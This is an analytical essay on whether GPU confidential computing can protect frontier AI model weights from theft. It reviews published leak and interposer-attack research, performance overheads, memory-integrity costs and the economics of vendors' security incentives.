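One experiment tested the firewall that should stop the host from looking inside the GPU. The researchers read the entire 16-megabyte window that a host normally uses to control an H100, four bytes at a time, for about 4.2 million readings. Turning on confidential mode cut the share of non-zero readings from 7.94 percent to 0.02 percent, or 1,042 readings, so the firewall hides nearly everything. But Nvidia has not documented what most of these control fields do, so nobody outside the company can say whether the 1,042 exceptions are harmless.

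Gu and colleagues also traced six routes by which data passes between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found leaks around the edges of several:

- The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the accompanying labels readable. A hostile host could follow the progress of commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some.
- Large memory transfers take measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size.
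- The signal that reports that the GPU has finished erasing memory is unprotected, so a host could tamper with it.

They did not recover any weights or user data through these leaks, and they reported them to Nvidia's security team.

The sixth route matters most to a lab. It runs through CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and carries the model weights, the users' data and the code that processes them. The main parts of CUDA are closed-source, so the researchers marked the security of this route as unknown. They could say how Nvidia would have to protect it and saw CUDA collect the right kinds of encryption keys, but could not confirm that CUDA always uses them properly.

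They also could not test several GPUs together, because their machine did not support that mode. Their experiments therefore do not test NVLink encryption on Blackwell and Rubin, which a frontier lab would need.

A small set of metadata leaks is a fairly good result for Nvidia's first-generation product. The public evidence indicates that the product did most of what Nvidia promised in the parts researchers were able to examine. That still falls short of the independent assurance on the state-grade list, though Nvidia may give some customers or governments access that it does not give academics.

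### Physical attacks for under $1,000

In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur divide physical attacks into "basic" ones, which are in scope, and "sophisticated physical attacks", which are out of scope. Their example of a basic attack is an interposer, a small circuit fitted between a component and its connector to record or change the traffic. A stated goal is that interposers on the server's main memory, or on the link to the GPU, must not leak data or code.

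Gu and colleagues give examples of the second kind, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring or the memory stacked beside it, which holds unencrypted data while the GPU works. They consider such an attack technically hard and likely to destroy the chip. The dense packaging gives the weights some protection, but Nvidia adopted it for other reasons and makes no promise about how much probing it would withstand.

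The server processor's memory is more exposed because it usually sits in plug-in modules on the circuit board. Nvidia relies on Intel or AMD to encrypt it. In September and October 2025, after the latest version of the white paper came out in August, university researchers and their partners published three attacks that used interposers to defeat this encryption. Two of the targets in the table, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect entire virtual machines, while Intel's older SGX protects a single application.

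| Attack | Equipment cost | Products affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on older DDR4 memory | Can read and change protected memory on Intel machines, and defeat attestation on AMD machines |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, on DDR4 memory | Can extract the machine's attestation key and forge reports |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on current DDR5 memory | Can extract secret keys and forge attestation, which also undermines Nvidia's confidential GPUs |

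TEE.fail attacked the processor that attests to the software controlling an Nvidia GPU, not the GPU itself. A customer of a confidential GPU machine relies on two reports, one about the processor's TEE and one about the GPU. An attacker who can forge the first can combine it with a genuine GPU report, and the customer's key service may then release the model's key to unprotected software. Gu and colleagues make the general point that whoever compromises the confidential virtual machine has effectively compromised the confidential GPU.

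RAND's SL1 attacker, an amateur, could afford the equipment for all three attacks but would lack the skill of the experienced research groups that developed them. Repeating a method is easier than inventing one, though, and a state with an SL5 budget could do both.

Intel and AMD both said that physical attacks of this kind fall outside what their products are meant to stop, and AMD said it had no plans to release mitigations for TEE.fail. They had some grounds for this, since their published threat models had already excluded such attacks. A full fix would also need new hardware, because the weakness lies in how the processor encrypts memory. The companies had simplified that encryption so that it could cover much more memory at a tolerable speed.

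A vendor's threat model affects which flaws it fixes. Gu and colleagues cite twelve publications on security flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, eight of them on AMD's system, and say that such flaws need prompt firmware and microcode updates. A vendor may also fix an attack outside its threat model when the repair is easy. In 2024 AMD issued a firmware update against BadRAM, an attack that used about $10 of equipment to tamper with memory modules. Battering RAM, an attack from some of the same researchers, got around that fix the following year, and AMD treated it as out of scope.

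Since these attacks, Nvidia has not claimed any broader protection. Its *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a guide to running proprietary models in confidential virtual machines that was last updated in June 2026, lists "side channels, or physical attack" among the things the system does not protect against, with no exception for basic physical attacks. That may be shorthand rather than a deliberate retreat, since the guide covers only one type of deployment. But it gives a lab no reason to expect protection from even a $50 interposer.

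A customer could easily miss the exclusion of physical attacks. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, from March 2026, lists what confidential containers leave unprotected: flaws in applications, attacks that shut the service down, software-only isolation, and network and storage security. The list omits physical attacks. VentureBeat's article on Rubin goes further and cites nation-state attackers as a reason to value the new rack's encryption. Encryption across a rack would obstruct a state that had hacked the host, but that state could still send someone to attack the server physically.

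### Guards and locked cages

Vendors can reasonably answer that an attacker has to reach a server before putting an interposer in it. A data center can prevent that with guards, cameras and locked cages, so vendors see little reason to redesign every chip.

For a large site, costs favor the vendors' choice to rely on the building's security rather than redesign the chip. Suppose a lab has 100,000 accelerators that cost $30,000 each, or $3 billion. A hundred guards at $150,000 a year each would cost $15 million a year, half a percent of the price of the chips. The lab needs most of those guards anyway, to stop people from stealing equipment or cutting cables. Redesigning the chip would raise costs for every buyer, including the many who already trust the security of their buildings.

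Guards also protect against methods that nobody has published yet, while a chip resists only what its designers foresaw. Opening a server usually means switching it off, so a lab can refuse to send a model's key to any machine that has gone offline until two people have inspected it. I expect these measures to add more security per dollar than a probe-resistant chip when the servers are in the lab's own building, with its own vetted staff.

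Bribery weakens the argument, because a state would bribe the people who have access. A lab with strict vetting should resist bribery better than the average company that RAND's specialists considered, but repairs give its technicians constant reasons to open machines. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware faults. When there are almost eight interruptions a day, one more server going offline attracts little attention, and a guard at the door cannot easily tell a repair from an attack. Requiring two people to be present helps, because the attacker then has to bribe both.

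Guards also cannot protect hardware before it arrives. Nertney and Mandakolathur themselves write that the highest level of trust takes more than restricted entry and vetted technicians, and that securing a system begins before anyone first turns it on. Attestation can expose a counterfeit GPU or altered firmware, but not a passive probe added to a circuit board in transit. The probe has no firmware to measure, so the GPU's report would look normal, and the buyer would have to find the probe by inspection.

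WireTap and TEE.fail describe attacks that guards at the lab's site cannot stop, because an attacker can buy a server and extract its attestation key elsewhere. A fake TEE that signs with that key can then request the model's key through software alone. A hardware ledger like Apple's would block the request, but only if the lab keeps the ledger complete and trustworthy.

The vendors' answer is weakest where the lab controls neither the building nor the law that applies to it. A host government can order a data center's guards to let its agents in. On a customer's own premises, the guards work for the party that is supposed to be unable to copy the model. Nvidia's guide says that the platform operator should not be trusted with unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory, but it excludes physical attack, even though the operator possesses the server. These positions are consistent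 only because the guide limits its claim of protection to access "through normal platform control".

These are also the places where Nvidia most wants to sell confidential computing, since a lab that trusted the building would need it less. A lab can avoid the risk by keeping its most valuable models in its own buildings and sending only less valuable ones to foreign sites and customers' server rooms. It then gives up some of the business that confidential computing was supposed to make possible, and it would pay no more than that business is worth for a chip that made the restriction unnecessary.

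## What stronger protection costs in speed, chip area and schedule

A chip that could safely hold a lab's best model in someone else's building would require greater sacrifices in speed, chip area and design time than today's accelerators do. Buyers lose some speed whenever they switch protection on. The vendor also has to make room on the chip for security circuits and spend time designing them, whether or not buyers use them. Researchers have measured the loss of speed fairly well, but mostly for protections that Nvidia already sells.

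### Where the speed goes

Confidential mode barely slows a GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) report that a B300, a top Blackwell GPU, multiplied large matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed in this mode. Nvidia protects the GPU's own memory with a firewall against outside access rather than encryption, so the GPU has nothing to decrypt while it calculates. The slowdown occurs when data or commands enter or leave the GPU.

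Copies between the server's processor and the GPU pass through bounce buffers in encrypted form. Yin and Wang found that copies within one program also have to queue, whereas software for running AI models normally overlaps them with computation. The transfer rate fell from 55.5 gigabytes per second to 11.3. The slowdown matters most while a server is loading a model, because afterwards the weights stay in the GPU's memory and much less data crosses the link.

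The processor also encrypts each command it sends to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that submitting one command to a B200, another Blackwell GPU, took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In one test, the GPU needed about 185 commands to produce one token for each of eight simultaneous requests. Protection added 2.3 milliseconds to this step, which normally took 4.5, and cut output by a third. Software can avoid most of this loss by sending commands in bundles. In a simplified version of the test, bundling all the commands for a step reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

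In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent and made short messages take about four times as long to arrive. A lab can reduce this traffic by splitting a model across fewer GPUs, but it cannot avoid it entirely because a frontier model does not fit on one.

### Nvidia's 98 percent and other measurements

Nvidia advertises "up to" 98 percent of unprotected performance with protection turned on. The figure comes from its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, which tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on an HGX B300 server. Nvidia varied the load from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, with prompts of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024. Protection reduced throughput, or tokens produced per second, by 1.0 to 7.5 percent. The average loss across the 14 combinations of load and prompt length was 3.9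 percent, and only two reached 98 percent of unprotected throughput.

Independent results vary much more. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found losses of 4 to 8 percent on H100s, which shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from a team at Mozilla's Anonym, found larger throughput losses of 15.0 and 17.5 percent for two models on an H100 in Google's cloud. The paper reports these as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides the gap by the slower, confidential speed, while the other studies divide by the unprotected speed.

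| Test | Hardware and work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 server, running a model with patched software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Chrapek | H100, running models | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, running two models | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, running models before software fixes | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, running models with tuned software | About 1–3% |
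| Asad and Grunseid | B200, running models with standard software | About 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training models | 10–20% |

Software explains much of the variation. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the lost speed by changing one setting, and up to 92 percent with a 30-line patch when many requests ran at once. A new loading program cut the time to load one model in confidential mode from 287 seconds to 8.4. The loss also depends on the type of work. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens and about 1 percent for answers of 2,048, because the GPUs exchange the most data while reading the prompt.

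These numbers call for some caution because most of Yin and Wang's results come from single runs, and both Blackwell studies come from companies in the confidential computing business. The Mozilla team is closer to an ordinary customer, and it advises setting aside 15 to 25 percent extra capacity at first. A frontier lab has engineers who can do the tuning, so overhead in the low single digits is a reasonable guess for a lab that runs a finished model on one server.

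The share of speed lost can also grow as GPUs improve. Yin and Wang found that similar software lost about 10 percent of its speed on the RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, and 26 percent on the B300. Faster chips finish the arithmetic sooner, but each encrypted crossing still adds the same delay.

Protection slows training more because the GPUs constantly exchange updates to the weights. Asad and Grunseid trained models of just over 40 billion weights on eight B200s. Throughput fell by 12 percent for a conventional model using 16-bit numbers and by 20 percent when it used 8-bit numbers. It fell by about 10 percent for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token.

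Without dedicated circuits, the slowdown would be far larger. Before Nvidia released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) imitated it by encrypting traffic between the GPUs with software running on their ordinary cores (*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*). Training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average. For GPT-2-XL, a small language model from 2019, it took 41.6 times as long, or about three times as long after tuning. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware, which probably accounts for most of the improvement since then, although the two studies used different models and software.

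Speed is also the reason that Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves this traffic unencrypted: Nvidia announced that it had removed NVLink encryption "to improve performance".

The slowdown is much less certain for a frontier training run, which spreads over many servers. Network cards normally write straight into GPU memory, but confidential mode blocked this on the system that Asad and Grunseid used. Data between servers therefore has to travel through the processors of both servers and their slow encrypted links. They did not measure the resulting slowdown, which could easily exceed the 10 to 20 percent they found inside one server. TDISP, the standard for admitting devices to a TEE, could restore the direct route once both the GPU and the network card support it.

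None of these tests includes the overhead of encrypting GPU memory or checking it for tampering, because Nvidia's products do neither. In a security conference talk, *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan (2025) lists protecting device memory among the problems that still need work, and calls performance and compatibility with existing code crucial for commercial adoption.

### Why memory integrity costs more than encryption

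If a processor keeps data in off-chip memory that an attacker can read and change, full protection takes four steps. Each step after the first adds data that the chip has to store and fetch.

1. Encrypt the data. The chip encrypts each line of memory, typically 64 bytes, as it leaves. The encrypted line is the same size as the original, so the only cost is a short delay.
2. Add a check value. The chip combines the line, its address and a secret key into a short code and stores the code in memory. On every read it fetches the code and recomputes it. An attacker who alters the line cannot produce a matching code.
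3. Add a counter. An attacker could still record a line together with its valid code and put both back later, which is a replay attack. The chip therefore counts the writes to each line and includes the count in the code, so that an old pair no longer matches.
4. Protect the counters. There are too many to keep on the chip, so they sit in the same exposed memory, where an attacker could roll them back too. The chip collects them into groups and gives each group its own counter and check value. It then groups those counters in the same way, until a single root remains that fits on the chip. The result is an integrity tree.

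A single read can now require fetching the data, its check value, its counter and one node from each level of the tree, until the chip reaches a node it already holds. A write has to update the counters along the same path. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) identifies these extra memory accesses as a significant overhead of integrity checking. They are a particular problem on an accelerator, which often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating.

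The check values and counters also take up memory. One possible scheme stores an 8-byte check value for each 64-byte line and uses a tree that packs eight counters and their own check value into each 64-byte node. Every line then needs 8 bytes for its check value, 8 for its counter and about 1.1 for its share of the higher levels. That is 17.1 bytes of overhead for 64 bytes of data, or 27 percent. On a B300 with 288 gigabytes of memory, the scheme would take up 61 gigabytes and leave 227 for the model. The tree would have ten levels in memory below the root. Intel's original SGX had a similar overhead, with such data taking 32 of every 128 megabytes of protected memory, according to *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024).

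An accelerator designer can do much better, because AI models use memory in a regular pattern. A finished model's weights don't change while it runs, so one version number can cover all of them. MGX, a research design, works out version numbers on the chip from the state of the computation, so it doesn't need to store counters. *SeDA* (2025) matches the size of the checked blocks to the way a model reads its data and adds check values for whole layers and the whole model. With one 8-byte check value for every 4,096 bytes and no stored counters, the B300 would give up about 0.6 gigabytes of memory. But the chip must fetch a whole block to check any part of it, so it runs more slowly when software reads memory in an unexpected order.

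GPU memory also needs this protection less than the server's main memory does, because it sits inside the chip's package, where the cheap interposers used in the 2025 attacks can't reach it. Full replay protection would therefore help a lab most on the server processor. Intel once sold processors that had it.

### How Intel dropped the SGX integrity tree

Intel's original SGX, launched in 2015, took all four steps. It could protect only 128 megabytes of memory, and later 256. A program that needed more had to keep moving data in and out of the protected region.

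Sunny and colleagues simulated the effect on standard test programs and found an average performance loss of 83 percent. Most of the loss came from the small size of the protected region. Moving data in and out would alone have caused an 82 percent loss, and the tree alone 17 percent. A larger tree would have avoided moving the data, but the tree itself would have slowed programs more. In the same simulations, the tree in Penglai, a research design whose tree covers 512 gigabytes, caused a 34 percent loss.

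Intel wanted to sell SGX to cloud companies, whose customers had begun to put entire applications inside it. Intel's paper *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to enlarge the protected region. Storing more counters on the chip would enlarge the region only in proportion to the space used. Adding a level to the tree would make the region eight times larger, but would use more memory and require another fetch. Intel instead removed the tree from its server processors and relied on ordinary memory encryption. According to Intel, the limit rose to 512 gigabytes per processor, about 2,000 times the earlier maximum.

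The new version kept its protection against hostile software, partly by marking protected lines with a spare bit in the server's error-correcting memory, but its protection against physical attack became much weaker. Johnson and colleagues' comparison shows it no longer detects physical tampering or replay. Its encryption also protects only against an attacker who sees the encrypted data once, because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Someone who keeps watching can build a dictionary of what each result means.

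Intel has since restored part of what it removed, as an optional mode on some processors (Intel, 2026). The mode stores a check value of 28 or 29 bits for each 64-byte line. The check value replaces some error-correction bits, so it adds no memory traffic but makes the memory less reliable. Intel rates the mode's protection against physical tampering as partial, and the mode still does not protect against physical replay.

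Intel already had replay protection, a feature on the state-grade list, in a shipping product, and removed it in 2021 to attract cloud customers who wanted more memory. The technical obstacle was real but may be shrinking. SecScale, a design proposed by Sunny and colleagues, checks whole pages of memory at a time and lets the processor use data before the check has finished. In simulation, it ran 10 percent faster than Penglai while covering the same 512 gigabytes. Intel would still need a reason to build something like it, and the customers who prompted the 2021 change had shown little interest in replay protection.

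### Room on the chip

A vendor cannot simply make a chip bigger to fit in more security, because the machines that print chips expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimeters (858 square millimeters) at a time. The H100's die (the piece of silicon itself) already measures 814 square millimeters. Blackwell exceeds that area by joining two large dies in one package, but each die must still fit within it. On a chip this full, security circuits displace compute cores, cache or the connections to memory and other chips. The connections are a particular problem because they need space along the die's edges, which is also the natural place to encrypt data as it leaves.

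Encryption itself probably takes little chip area. Around 2010, Intel engineers built an AES encryption engine that handled 53 gigabits per second in 0.052 square millimeters. A B300 moves about 8 terabytes per second to and from its memory, so it would need roughly 1,200 of these engines, which would take up 63 square millimeters if made with the same manufacturing process. If modern manufacturing shrinks them twentyfold, which is a cautious assumption, they would take up about 3 square millimeters, or around 0.2 percent of the area of the B300's two dies. This estimate leaves out wiring, buffers and the circuits for check values, so the true figure could be several times higher.

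An integrity tree would mainly take up chip area that could otherwise be used for cache. In the B300 scheme above, the chip could keep one of the tree's middle levels in about 7 megabytes of on-chip memory. It could then drop every level above that one, leaving four levels in ordinary memory instead of ten. For comparison, the H100 has 50 megabytes of shared cache.

Resistance to side channels takes far more chip area. One standard defense, masking, splits each secret value into random parts and processes them separately, so that the power drawn does not reveal the secret. This usually at least doubles the size of a circuit. That is acceptable for a small encryption engine, but masking the compute cores would remove much of the performance that customers are buying. For the cores, shielding the server or the room is likely to be cheaper. Sensors that detect someone opening the machine can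 also go in the package or the server's housing, where they take up almost no die area.

Chip area rules out the strongest form of some protections on the state-grade list, but it doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle to memory encryption or even memory integrity. Speed and memory capacity matter more for those two.

### Fitting security into a yearly release

Nvidia now releases a new generation or major upgrade of its data-center GPUs about once a year. Each takes several years to develop, so different teams work on several at once.

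Early in development, engineers can add a large feature at moderate cost. After the design freeze, they normally only fix faults. When they have checked the design, they send it to the factory, a step known as tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils used to print each layer of the chip, and the first chips come back some months later. The vendor tests them before starting full production.

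A change after the design freeze means repeating much of the checking. A change after tape-out requires a re-spin, with new masks and another wait for the factory. If the fix affects only the upper layers of wiring, the factory can sometimes save time by finishing wafers it has held back. Adding memory integrity would require deeper changes, because it alters the memory controllers and how data flows through them. Even a limited change can delay a chip. In 2024 Nvidia altered a Blackwell mask because too few of the chips worked, and press reports put the delay at about three months.

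A vendor will therefore rarely delay a chip for a security feature that isn't ready. It will ship the chip without the feature and aim to include it in the next generation. Each such decision leaves buyers with weaker security for only a year, but the vendor faces the same pressure the following year.

How much outside evaluation disrupts this schedule depends on when it happens. Evaluators who examine the design before tape-out may find faults while they are still easy to fix, but the vendor has to trust them with its most valuable secrets. The timing is much worse if customers insist on a finished certificate before they buy, because official validation of a cryptographic module in the US has often taken more than a year, and the next generation may be on sale by then. A vendor can reduce the problem by having a small component evaluated, such as the root of trust, and reusing it in several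 generations. That works less well for memory controllers and links, which change with almost every generation.

AI tools should make some of this assurance cheaper. Chip companies have used mathematical proof on parts of their processors since the 1990s, when a division fault in the Pentium cost Intel $475 million. The method has been expensive because specialists had to write most of the proofs. AI systems can now write very long proofs that a computer can check, and review firmware for flaws much faster than people can. The cost of proving that a memory controller rejects replayed data, for example, is probably falling quickly.

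The saving is smaller for protection against physical attacks, because a proof about a chip's logic doesn't cover the power the chip draws or what a probe can pick up. The proof also covers only the design, and the factory could make something different. Someone still has to decide what to prove, and attackers can search for flaws with the same tools. A vendor under pressure to release every year may use the time it saves to ship sooner, with no more assurance than before.

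### What 2 percent and one month cost

Suppose a lab buys 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, or $4 billion in total. (This assumed price is somewhat above the $30,000 used earlier to compare chips with guards.) If protection reduces throughput by 2 percent, the lab loses the work of 2,000 accelerators, which cost $80 million. The table repeats the calculation for some of the measured losses.

| Case | Throughput lost | Accelerators' worth of work | Value at $40,000 each |
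|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed loss | 2% | 2,000 | $80 million |
| Average of Nvidia's 14 tests | 3.9% | 3,900 | $156 million |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 12% | 12,000 | $480 million |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 20% | 20,000 | $800 million |

The calculation assumes that every accelerator is always busy and that a loss measured on one server applies to the whole fleet. It counts only the purchase price, but electricity would add little, because Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode does not increase power use.

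The lab bears the slowdown and can avoid it by switching protection off. A lab that fears losing a model worth billions should readily accept a 2 percent slowdown. At 12 percent or more, it has a strong incentive to train without encryption between GPUs and rely on guards instead.

The vendor's largest risk is delay. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, or about $35.9 billion a month. A one-month delay could cost at most that much in sales, and the real loss would be much lower because Nvidia would keep selling the previous generation and many customers would wait. If it permanently lost 10 percent of one month's sales, again an assumption, it would lose $3.6 billion in revenue. At its gross margin of about 75 percent, that is $2.7 billion in gross profit, more than thirty times the lab's $80 million.

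Giving chip area to security circuits costs less at any one time than a delay, but the cost continues for as long as the chip is on sale. If those circuits reduced the performance of every data-center chip Nvidia sells by 2 percent, and prices fell in proportion, Nvidia would lose about $720 million a month. That is $8.6 billion a year, more than twice the assumed cost of the delay. Planning the feature before the design freeze would avoid most of the delay but none of this loss. A security feature that slows the chip only when a customer switches it on is therefore much easier for a vendor to accept than one that slows every chip.

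## When a vendor profits from building stronger security

A vendor deciding on a security feature compares two versions of the same chip, one with the feature and one without. It profits from adding the feature when the extra sales and the higher price bring in more than it gives up in design work, chip area, performance and time:

**extra sales + extra price > design cost + area + lost performance + delay**

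| Term | What it means for the vendor |
|---|---|
| Extra sales | Profit on chips that nobody would have bought without the feature |
| Extra price | The additional amount that buyers pay for chips they would have bought anyway |
| Design cost | Engineers, checking, and any outside evaluation |
| Area | Profit lost because security circuits displace circuits that would make every chip faster |
| Lost performance | Profit lost because the chip runs more slowly with protection on, and buyers pay less for it |
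| Delay | Profit lost because the chip goes on sale later |

All six terms are profits or costs over the chip's whole time on sale. The right-hand side depends heavily on the type of feature. By the earlier estimates for Nvidia, a month's delay costs about $2.7 billion, and circuits that slow every chip by 2 percent cost $8.6 billion a year. A feature that engineers plan early and customers can switch off avoids most of both costs, leaving mainly the cost of design.

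### What halving the risk of theft is worth

The left-hand side starts with what protection is worth to a buyer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab would lose $10 billion if its weights were stolen, the chance of theft is 5 percent a year, and a new chip feature halves that chance. The lab's expected loss falls from $500 million a year to $250 million, so it should be willing to pay up to $250 million a year for the feature.

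Suppose also that the theft would cost outsiders $100 billion. These outsiders might be victims of cyberattacks that use the stolen model, or citizens of a country whose rival gains a military advantage.

| Who bears the loss | Loss from a theft | Yearly value of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | $10 billion | $250 million |
| Outsiders | $100 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Total | $110 billion | $2.75 billion |

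No buyer pays for the $2.5 billion benefit to outsiders, because they aren't party to the sale. If the feature cost $1 billion a year, building it would leave the world $1.75 billion a year better off, but no vendor could recover the cost from the lab. If it cost $100 million, the lab's own benefit would be enough to justify paying for it. So the harm to outsiders changes the outcome only for features that cost between $250 million and $2.75 billion a year, since the market can supply cheaper ones and more expensive ones aren't worth building.

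The lab gets one-eleventh of the total benefit whatever the chance of theft, because that chance affects both losses equally. In reality the share could be much smaller. A lab whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, so it loses money mainly if the thief competes for its customers. If a foreign military used the model in secret, the lab might lose almost no money.

Halving the risk is also a generous assumption for one chip feature. A thief who cannot probe the chip can try other routes to the weights, or steal the research behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 ways to steal a lab's methods, and a person can pass on some of those methods in a brief conversation. If the feature cut the yearly chance of theft only from 5 percent to 4 percent, it would be worth $100 million a year to the lab.

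### How much of the $250 million reaches the vendor

The lab would pay the full $250 million only if it had no alternative. If guards and inspections could remove half of the risk, the chip would add only $125 million in value. The lab will also try to keep part of the benefit, and if it rents its accelerators, so will the cloud company. Sellers charge zero to ten percent extra for today's confidential machines, which suggests that they collect little of the value separately.

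Suppose, generously, that five labs each value the feature at $250 million a year and the vendor captures half of that value. The vendor would earn $625 million a year, enough to recover an assumed design cost of $500 million in under a year. Making up for a one-month delay would take more than four years, and the earnings would never cover the loss from slowing every chip by 2 percent.

A vendor could earn more from extra sales than from what labs would pay to prevent theft. If a probe-resistant chip made labs willing to put their best models in customers' own buildings, the vendor might sell another 50,000 accelerators a year. At $40,000 each and a 75 percent gross margin, those sales would add $1.5 billion in annual gross profit.

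However, Nvidia can also reach those customers with open models. In December 2026 it launched Nemotron 4, a high-end open model, as part of a push for companies to run AI on their own hardware, according to *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026). Open models' weights don't need protection because anyone can download them. As these models improve, Nvidia gains fewer extra sales from making its chips secure enough for a lab's secret models.

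### The 37 percent rule

Even a firm that bears the whole loss from a theft should not try to remove all of the risk. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out the standard model of how much it should spend. Their firm holds information with a vulnerability *v*, the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more. *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks at all. Spending *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S(z, v)*, so the firm's expected net benefit is:

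[*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. That point depends on how quickly spending lowers the chance of a breach. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas for that chance, *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), in which α and β measure how productive the spending is. In both families, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the original expected loss *vL*.

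It is often much lower. In the first formula, if β = 1, α = 0.00001, *L* = $400,000 and vulnerability is 50 percent, the expected loss is $200,000 and the firm should spend about $41,400. That lowers an attack's chance of success from 50 percent to about 35 percent. The firm accepts the remaining expected loss of about $141,400 because reducing it further would cost more than it saves.

Under the second formula, with the same α and *L*, the firm should spend nothing when its vulnerability is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent. Above 70 percent, the information is so exposed that an affordable amount of protection barely helps. A lab that thinks a determined state would get in anyway could reason the same way and concentrate on keeping out criminals.

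In the earlier example, the lab's expected loss is $500 million a year, so the rule would cap its spending on all defenses against theft, including guards and staff vetting, at about $184 million. The same percentage applied to the combined loss of the lab and outsiders gives a cap of about $2 billion.

The rule fits chips poorly, though, because of its assumptions:

- The firm is risk-neutral, so it cares only about the average outcome. A firm that feared ruin would spend more.
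- There is one period and one threat, and the firm cannot make an attack less likely.
- Each extra dollar buys some protection, but less than the dollar before it.
- The firm has no new fixed costs, because it is adding to security that it already has.
- The loss is limited. Gordon and Loeb exclude national assets and catastrophic losses.

A new chip has a very large fixed cost and is useless until it is finished. Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost can push spending above the 37 percent limit, or stop the firm from investing at all. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a review of the model, reports that later mathematicians extended the rule to many more formulas, while others found cases where it fails. The 37 percent figure therefore can't be used to predict what labs will spend. The more robust lesson is that a profit-seeking firm stops spending well before its defenses are as strong as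 they could be, even when a breach would harm nobody else.

### Outsiders' losses and rival labs

Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, argues that market forces alone will not secure AI systems, because companies compete and bear only a fraction of the harm. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a back door in an AI system to exploit in wartime. The back door doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. The problem therefore includes tampering as well as theft, and the lab may not lose any customers over tampering.

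The competition argument is that a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Google's and Anthropic's policies support this argument, since both say the whole industry should adopt the highest levels of security together. The argument is stronger the more security costs. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Ladish expected commercial incentives to get some companies to SL3 or even SL4, but not to SL5.

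A lab would struggle to give up a third of its budget while its rivals gave up nothing. But that estimate covers everything in SL5, including isolated networks and vetted staff, and Ladish said it was not well calibrated. The chip's share of the burden can be far smaller. A lab running a finished model loses only a few percent of its speed to today's chip protections, which is unlikely to decide a race. The argument about rivals is much stronger for training, where measured losses reach 10 to 20 percent.

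A feature that comes with every chip also doesn't put one lab behind another, because it slows all of them down. Competition between vendors then matters more. If the feature made all of Nvidia's chips 2 percent slower and AMD didn't add it, some buyers who don't care about the feature would switch to AMD.

### Buyers who cannot see the difference

A buyer can measure a chip's speed in an afternoon but may never learn how well it resists attack by a state. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Sellers know which cars are bad, the "lemons", but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, applied the idea to security products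 in 2001.

Suppose a buyer would pay $1,000 extra for a chip that really resists probing and nothing extra for one that is falsely claimed to. If half of the claims are false and the buyer can't tell which, it will offer at most $500 extra. A vendor that spends $700 per chip on real resistance then loses $200 on each sale, while a vendor that makes a false claim gains $500.

Sales material for confidential computing makes quality hard to judge. Nvidia's product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, promises protection "regardless of where the platform or workload is running", but the company's technical guide excludes physical attacks, whose likelihood depends heavily on where the machine is. Attestation helps only partly, because it proves which chip a customer is using but not how well that chip would resist a probe.

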